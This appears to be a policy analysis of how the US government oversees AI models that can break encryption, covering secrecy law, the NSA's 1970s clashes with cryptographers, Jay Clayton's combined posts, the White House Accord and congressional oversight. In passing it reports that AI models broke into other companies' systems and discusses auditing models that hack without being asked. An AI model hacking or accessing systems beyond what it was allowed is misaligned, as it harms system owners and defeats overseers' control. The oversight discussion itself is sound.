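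Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application if disclosure would harm national security. Violating the order is punishable by up to two years in prison. But the power applies only when someone files for a patent, and a company that has found a way to break the internet's encryption is very unlikely to do so. The Act could therefore affect new encryption products, but it would do almost nothing about attacks on encryption.

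#### Free speech

A rule that stopped researchers from publishing would be a prior restraint, an order forbidding speech before it happens. American courts rarely allow prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claim that publication would harm national security.

Courts have applied similar reasoning to encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals court held in 1999 that export rules on encryption source code were an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court ruled in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that source code is protected speech. Neither case gives researchers an unlimited right to publish a working attack on banks, but the government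 would have to prove that publication posed a specific and serious danger, not just that the research concerned cryptography.

Security clearances offer the government a way around this problem. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for review, even though the government did not claim his book contained classified information. Someone who signs a similar agreement to keep working at an AI company would have much less freedom to publish than a professor who never signed one.

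A company that pauses voluntarily is unlikely to sue, and academics have no constitutional right to use its models. Academics might have a claim if officials coerced the company into silencing them. The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech they dislike. But it would be difficult to prove that a polite request was a threat, especially when the request is secret.

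### The NSA and the professors, 1977 to 1981

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious work on codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption, and a group at MIT followed with RSA.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference on information theory at Cornell University. He warned that publishing papers on cryptography could break arms export laws. Meyer did not mention that he worked for the NSA, and the agency said he had acted on his own. MIT temporarily stopped mailing the RSA paper, which thousands of people had requested. At Cornell, Hellman presented his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyer worried that a long prosecution would harm the students' careers.

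The NSA also tried to gain influence through research funding. Its officials suggested to the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, that only the NSA had authority to fund work on cryptography. The foundation asked for the legal basis and did not get one, though it agreed to let the NSA review proposals. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, learned that the NSA wanted to fund part of his research instead of the foundation. He refused because he feared the agency would classify his results.

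The clearest orders came under patent law. In 1978 George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and a group of inventors in Seattle who had designed a voice scrambler each received a secrecy order. Both cases caused an outcry, and the government lifted the orders before the end of the year. Meanwhile, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that using the arms export rules to control scientists' public work on cryptography was unconstitutional. It thought a narrower system of review might be constitutional if it had precise standards and proper safeguards.

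Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, argued publicly for review, which was unusual for the head of such a secretive agency. In a 1979 speech he warned that "unrestrained public discussion of cryptologic matters" would damage both of the NSA's missions. Foreign governments could learn from academic papers that their codes were weak and replace them. They could also learn how to attack American codes. He compared the problem with atomic energy, where the law already restricted some privately developed information. But he also wanted to talk to the academics and accepted that they had legitimate interests.

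The American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought the two sides together in the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency would explain any objections as far as secrecy allowed, and an advisory committee with outside members would consider disputes. Authors could still publish regardless of the outcome. Davida dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraints were unnecessary and would damage research.

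Some researchers sent the NSA their papers, and it seldom objected. The academic field kept growing and held the first of its annual CRYPTO conferences that August. The damage Inman predicted is hard to assess, since the NSA would not disclose which foreign codes it could no longer read. But the open research of those years produced most of the encryption that now protects American banks and companies, so the country would probably have lost a great deal if he had won stronger controls.

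The voluntary scheme affected companies differently. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented at Cornell. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, complied. A reviewer then passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who put it on the internet.

### Why unreleased models are different

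The NSA wanted to read the professors' papers before they published them. That kind of review would miss most of what worries the agency now, because Anthropic and OpenAI have already said they will not publish their methods. The agency wants to know about an attack when a model finds it, and to control who can use the model to find others.

Secrecy is also harder to maintain when an AI model produces the research. Restricting a paper protects its contents, at least until someone rediscovers them, but restricting the results of an AI experiment leaves the ability that produced them in the model, and customers may gain access to it when the company releases the model. The companies' safeguards and their protection against theft therefore matter more than any rule about papers.

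The balance between defense and intelligence collection inside the NSA has also changed. Inman worried partly that good public codes would make foreign messages unreadable. The findings of 2026 concern weaknesses in encryption that Americans depend on, so NSA staff who protect US systems have a far stronger reason to want the problem fixed quickly, while those who gather foreign intelligence have a reason to want the fix delayed abroad.

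Finally, the professors could complain in public, and their complaints ended the secrecy orders of 1978. An AI company that depends on the government's goodwill is in Xerox's position. The 1981 group's advisory committee is still worth copying, and some of its members could come from the panel of 21 cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers. The 1981 committee was meant to hear authors who disagreed with the NSA, but a new one would also have to hear from people outside the agreement, such as academics who have lost access to a model, because a company that has quietly agreed to stop has little reason to bring a dispute.

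## One official in charge of intelligence, AI and cyber policy

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was acting head of the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) when it signed the encryption warning of 2 December. He had led the office for about ten days and the White House's AI task force for two months. Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA Director to consult the National Cyber Director before deciding whether a model is covered. For now, the NSA Director must therefore consult the official who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies.

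### Three posts in four months

Clayton, a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, became Director of National Intelligence in August. Trump told Axios that Clayton would be a good option for AI czar (Lotz and Curi, 2026, *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). On 4 October Trump made him head of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

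News broke on 19 November that Sean Cairncross was leaving the cyber post. Trump announced the same day that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would replace him. She was initially to be acting director, according to *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026). Three days later, the plan was instead for Clayton to act as director while the Senate considered Davies for the permanent job, and for her to work in the office as his senior adviser. A White House official said strong support for Davies had persuaded Trump to nominate her, according to *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026).

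The law probably also played a part. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act generally bars a nominee from serving as acting head of the same office unless she has already been its deputy for at least 90 days. Davies came from another department, so once Trump decided to nominate her, someone else had to fill in. The Act does not explain why he picked the intelligence chief, since it would have let him choose almost any official the Senate had confirmed to another post, including many with no responsibility for the NSA.

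The arrangement may also last longer than "acting" suggests, because the Act allows about seven months of temporary service after a vacancy opens, and longer while a nomination is pending. The Senate does not appear to have confirmed Davies by early December.

### Why Cairncross left

The published reasons for Cairncross's departure differ, and all come from unnamed sources. Two sources told Axios that he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats take control in January. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) add in *Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate* that their sources described the departure as amicable.

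Matishak writes that Stephen Miller had reportedly pushed for it, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Matishak calls Miller the president's chief of staff, a post that Susie Wiles held in October, so at least one detail in this account looks wrong. Geller writes that Cairncross had lost favour after clashing with other officials over AI security.

All three could be true. An official who has lost powerful colleagues' support might well decide against two more years, and everyone involved would then have a reason to call the departure amicable. The choice of Davies is weak evidence that the complaint about credentials mattered. She has nearly two decades of technology experience at companies such as Unilever and Siemens, but a president replacing a cyber director for any reason would probably look for someone with that background.

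Clayton took over an ONCD that had shrunk during Trump's second term. Its head of policy, Thomas Lind, left in June and joined OpenAI in October. With fewer specialists, the office has to rely more on other agencies' technical judgement, which for questions about hacking mostly means the NSA's.

### The Super Intelligence Force

"Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. He said the task force would coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead and would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force reports to Trump and Wiles. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that he did not say what powers it would have.

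Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. None of the four joined to represent the NSA or ONCD, but the NSA is part of Michael's department, and Clayton has since taken over ONCD. Michael wrote the memorandum that justified calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the company now discusses its safety controls with an official who argued for removing it from military work.

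The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for answering questions about how the government should handle AI. If the count runs from that day, the window closes on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, members commissioned a report from the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It will cover three areas:

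- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- control of models and accountability for them

David Sacks, whose phone call stopped the signing in May, was co-chairing that council in the spring. If he still has influence there, the report is unlikely to recommend compulsory reviews.

### The Accord of 29 September

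Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence five days before he announced the task force. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

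The companies promised controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, meaning what the models can do and whether they behave as their developers intend. They also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Independent auditors would assess whether the systems work as designed, and an independent committee of each company's board would review progress.

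Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The Accord had no dates until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what they agreed:

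- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

These are modest promises. The January board meeting is only a goal, and a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no set date to finish.

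None of the Accord's reported terms gives the NSA or ONCD a role. Its auditors are to look at whether a model hacks without being asked, while the NSA's benchmark measures how well a model can hack when someone wants it to. The two are connected because an uncontrolled agent does more damage if it is good at breaking into systems. The NSA's result would therefore be useful to an auditor, but no public term entitles the auditor to see it.

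The government may have more leverage over companies than the word "voluntary" suggests. According to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), the task force is concentrating on using current law to get companies to behave responsibly. The FTC can sue companies for deceptive claims, which might include a public promise about safety that a company ignored. That threat is more credible because the FTC's chairman is a vice chair of the task force. The law firm WilmerHale advises developers to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress and regulators (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

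### The NSA's two superiors

The NSA Director answers to the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, who has legal command of the agency. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the NSA's intelligence work but does not run the agency day to day. He sets priorities for what the intelligence agencies collect and shapes their shared budget, and the Secretary must seek his agreement before recommending a new NSA director to the president.

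The War Department's side makes decisions about covered models, and Section 3 gives the Director of National Intelligence no part in them. Clayton's temporary post has now given the intelligence director a place in the process anyway.

| Clayton's post | Whom he answers to | His part in reviewing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Director of National Intelligence | The president | None under Section 3, but he oversees the NSA's intelligence work |
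| Chair of the Super Intelligence Force | Trump and Wiles | None under Section 3, but he deals with developers over the Accord |
| Acting National Cyber Director | The president | The NSA Director must consult him on whether a model is covered |

### Does the consultation still bring in an outside view?

The NSA Director can still satisfy the order by consulting Clayton, but the reason for consulting the National Cyber Director in particular is now weaker. Cairncross did not oversee an intelligence agency. His job was to advise the president on the country's cybersecurity, including that of the hospitals and banks that would suffer if the NSA set the threshold too high.

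In the invented case of Heron, the NSA finds the model slightly below the threshold, and CISA thinks the finding is wrong. Cairncross could have argued CISA's case without worrying about what intelligence agencies wanted from the model. Clayton has to consider their interests too, and it is hard to predict which side that would lead him to take. Designating Heron would give the government access before the trusted partners, which the agencies might like. But the partners would then use Heron to fix flaws that the agencies might want to exploit.

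Clayton's advice is also harder to ignore. An NSA director could disregard what Cairncross said, but Clayton has a say in the agency's budget and priorities. The consultation is therefore more influential but less independent. This change helps if the main risk is that the NSA disregards sound advice, but does harm if the main risk is that everyone involved shares the NSA's assumptions.

The order also entitles two outside officials to be heard: the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the head of CISA. CISA has less influence than it should because Nick Andersen is only its acting head. Trump's nominee to lead the agency, Michael LoSapio, faces opposition after refusing to say who won the 2020 election. Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, have said they will place holds on his nomination.

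The memorandum of 5 June creates a more awkward overlap, because the Director of National Intelligence helps write its AI risk strategy and the National Cyber Director reviews it. The strategy was due on 3 October, before Clayton took over the cyber office. If it was finished late or is revised while he holds both jobs, he will be reviewing his own work. The National Cyber Director also reviews the standard methods intelligence agencies use to test AI, so Clayton now checks methods for agencies he oversees.

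### One official or several?

The events of the spring are the best argument for putting one person in charge. Bessent and Cairncross argued about who was responsible for what, Commerce fought the intelligence agencies over testing, and companies could not tell whose instructions to follow. Costello and Montgomery had predicted that a National Cyber Director would be only as effective as his standing with the president allowed. Clayton has that standing, and in October Gold found mostly positive opinions of his work on the task force.

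Clayton can also declassify some information, which Cairncross could not do because the National Cyber Director has no power over classification. Under Executive Order 13526, the Director of National Intelligence may declassify information about intelligence activities after consulting the agency that produced it. If the NSA's test results fall under that rule, Clayton could release a result that hospitals need to know about.

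Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers of Auburn University's McCrary Institute, which studies threats to infrastructure, support part of this case. They argue that warnings accomplish little unless someone has "the authority, resources and responsibility to act". But *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026), published before Trump chose Clayton, also warns that a new job title will achieve little without clear objectives, powers and accountability. Trump named a leader without stating the job's powers, so the task force does not yet meet that standard. Cilluffo and Sellers also want independent evaluators inside the laboratories who are free to publish safety findings, which is much more than the Accord provides.

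The encryption announcement was an early test of unified leadership, and it went poorly. Clayton led ONCD and oversaw the NSA, yet the two issued statements on the same day that seemed to conflict. He had been in the cyber post for less than two weeks, and the NSA's warning about military networks may have gone through Hegseth's department, but putting one official in charge should still help prevent contradictory messages.

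A former CISA official told Axios that the shake-up could give Clayton more influence over cybersecurity and concentrate authority in the White House. Another CISA official worried that the appointments suggest the administration will "cede the narrative back to the companies" (Sabin, 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*). That worry proved correct on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI, rather than the government, finally explained that the encryption findings had nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice papers.

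A third person, a former senior cyber official, blamed constant turnover and said there was "no cyber leadership team in place". This complaint is more about vacancies than about Clayton, and confirming Davies would partly address it.

Intelligence chiefs also have a reason to stay out of policy. Their analysts tell the president what rivals can do, and the president needs to trust that nobody has shaped those assessments to support a policy. Clayton now oversees the analysts who judge how close China is to the US in AI, and he also leads the effort to keep the US ahead. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, notes that the job puts Clayton in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which is unusual for a spy chief.

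Congress anticipated a version of this problem in the National Security Act, which bars the Director of National Intelligence from also heading the CIA or any other intelligence agency. The bar does not cover ONCD, which is not an intelligence agency, but a person who oversees several agencies can lose impartiality by running an office meant to question them, just as they can by running one of them.

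A senior administration official defended the arrangement to Sabin, saying that Clayton intends to serve only until the Senate confirms Davies and that his other work overlaps with cybersecurity. That overlap makes him quick to brief, but it also makes him a poor substitute for an outside adviser.

On balance, putting one official in charge makes sense for the task force but not for the consultation. Somebody has to settle disputes between departments, and an official the president trusts is a reasonable choice. But the NSA makes its decision in secret, so it needs at least one strong adviser who has no stake in intelligence collection. While he holds both posts, Clayton could have ONCD's staff put their view of each model in writing before he adds his own. They would still work for him, but the record would show later whether anyone had disagreed.

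Davies would restore some of the separation. She comes from the NSA's parent department, but as National Cyber Director she would answer to the president, not Hegseth. She would also have to compete with Clayton for Trump's attention, and he would presumably keep his other two posts.

### What Congress can inspect

Davies's nomination is senators' most immediate opportunity to ask her to promise that she will give written advice on covered models and share it with the relevant committees. If the current Senate does not confirm her, the Democratic majority that takes over in January will have more leverage to insist on this promise, but Clayton will probably stay in the post longer in the meantime.

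Three senators in Sabin's article discuss CISA, though none in the article comments on Clayton's posts. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said LoSapio was "completely lacking in the independence and objectivity" the job needs. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, complained that he had not made the case for more resources. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, wants CISA to help agencies find and patch their flaws. Their concerns are relevant because CISA's head is one of the two remaining outsiders with a say on covered models.

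In Congress, the intelligence committees oversee the NSA's spying, the armed services committees oversee it as part of the War Department, and the homeland security committees deal with CISA and the National Cyber Director. The president must keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but the NSA could argue that testing an American company's model is defensive work and falls outside that duty. Members with clearances can ask for the determinations anyway, along with a record of whom the NSA Director consulted and what they advised.

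Combining the posts makes it easier for Congress to question the official who holds them. An AI czar would normally be a White House adviser who didn't need Senate confirmation, and such advisers often decline to testify. Clayton has to appear before committees as intelligence chief, so members can question him about all three jobs, and he cannot refer them to the National Cyber Director. He testified to the House homeland security committee about technology outages on 18 November. But he can still withhold information on grounds of secrecy. Four days later, in a television interview, he declined to discuss reported cyberattacks on the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

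The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, could examine whether the review process works, but two things may limit it. First, Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in his budget office, to lead it for a 15-year term. Ueland has promised to oversee the administration he worked for and said, "I'm not here as a plant," according to a headline beside DiMolfetta (2026), *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. Second, under a 2010 law, the Director of National Intelligence issues the directive that governs auditors' access to intelligence agencies' information.

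The developers' own files may be easier to get. WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight in the coming year, with inquiries starting early in the new Congress. It advises AI companies to review their past dealings with the government and their rules for keeping documents. A company would need proper safeguards to give a committee classified test results, but its calendars and unclassified emails could show when officials asked it to delay a model or pause its research, which office asked, and whether anyone called the request voluntary.
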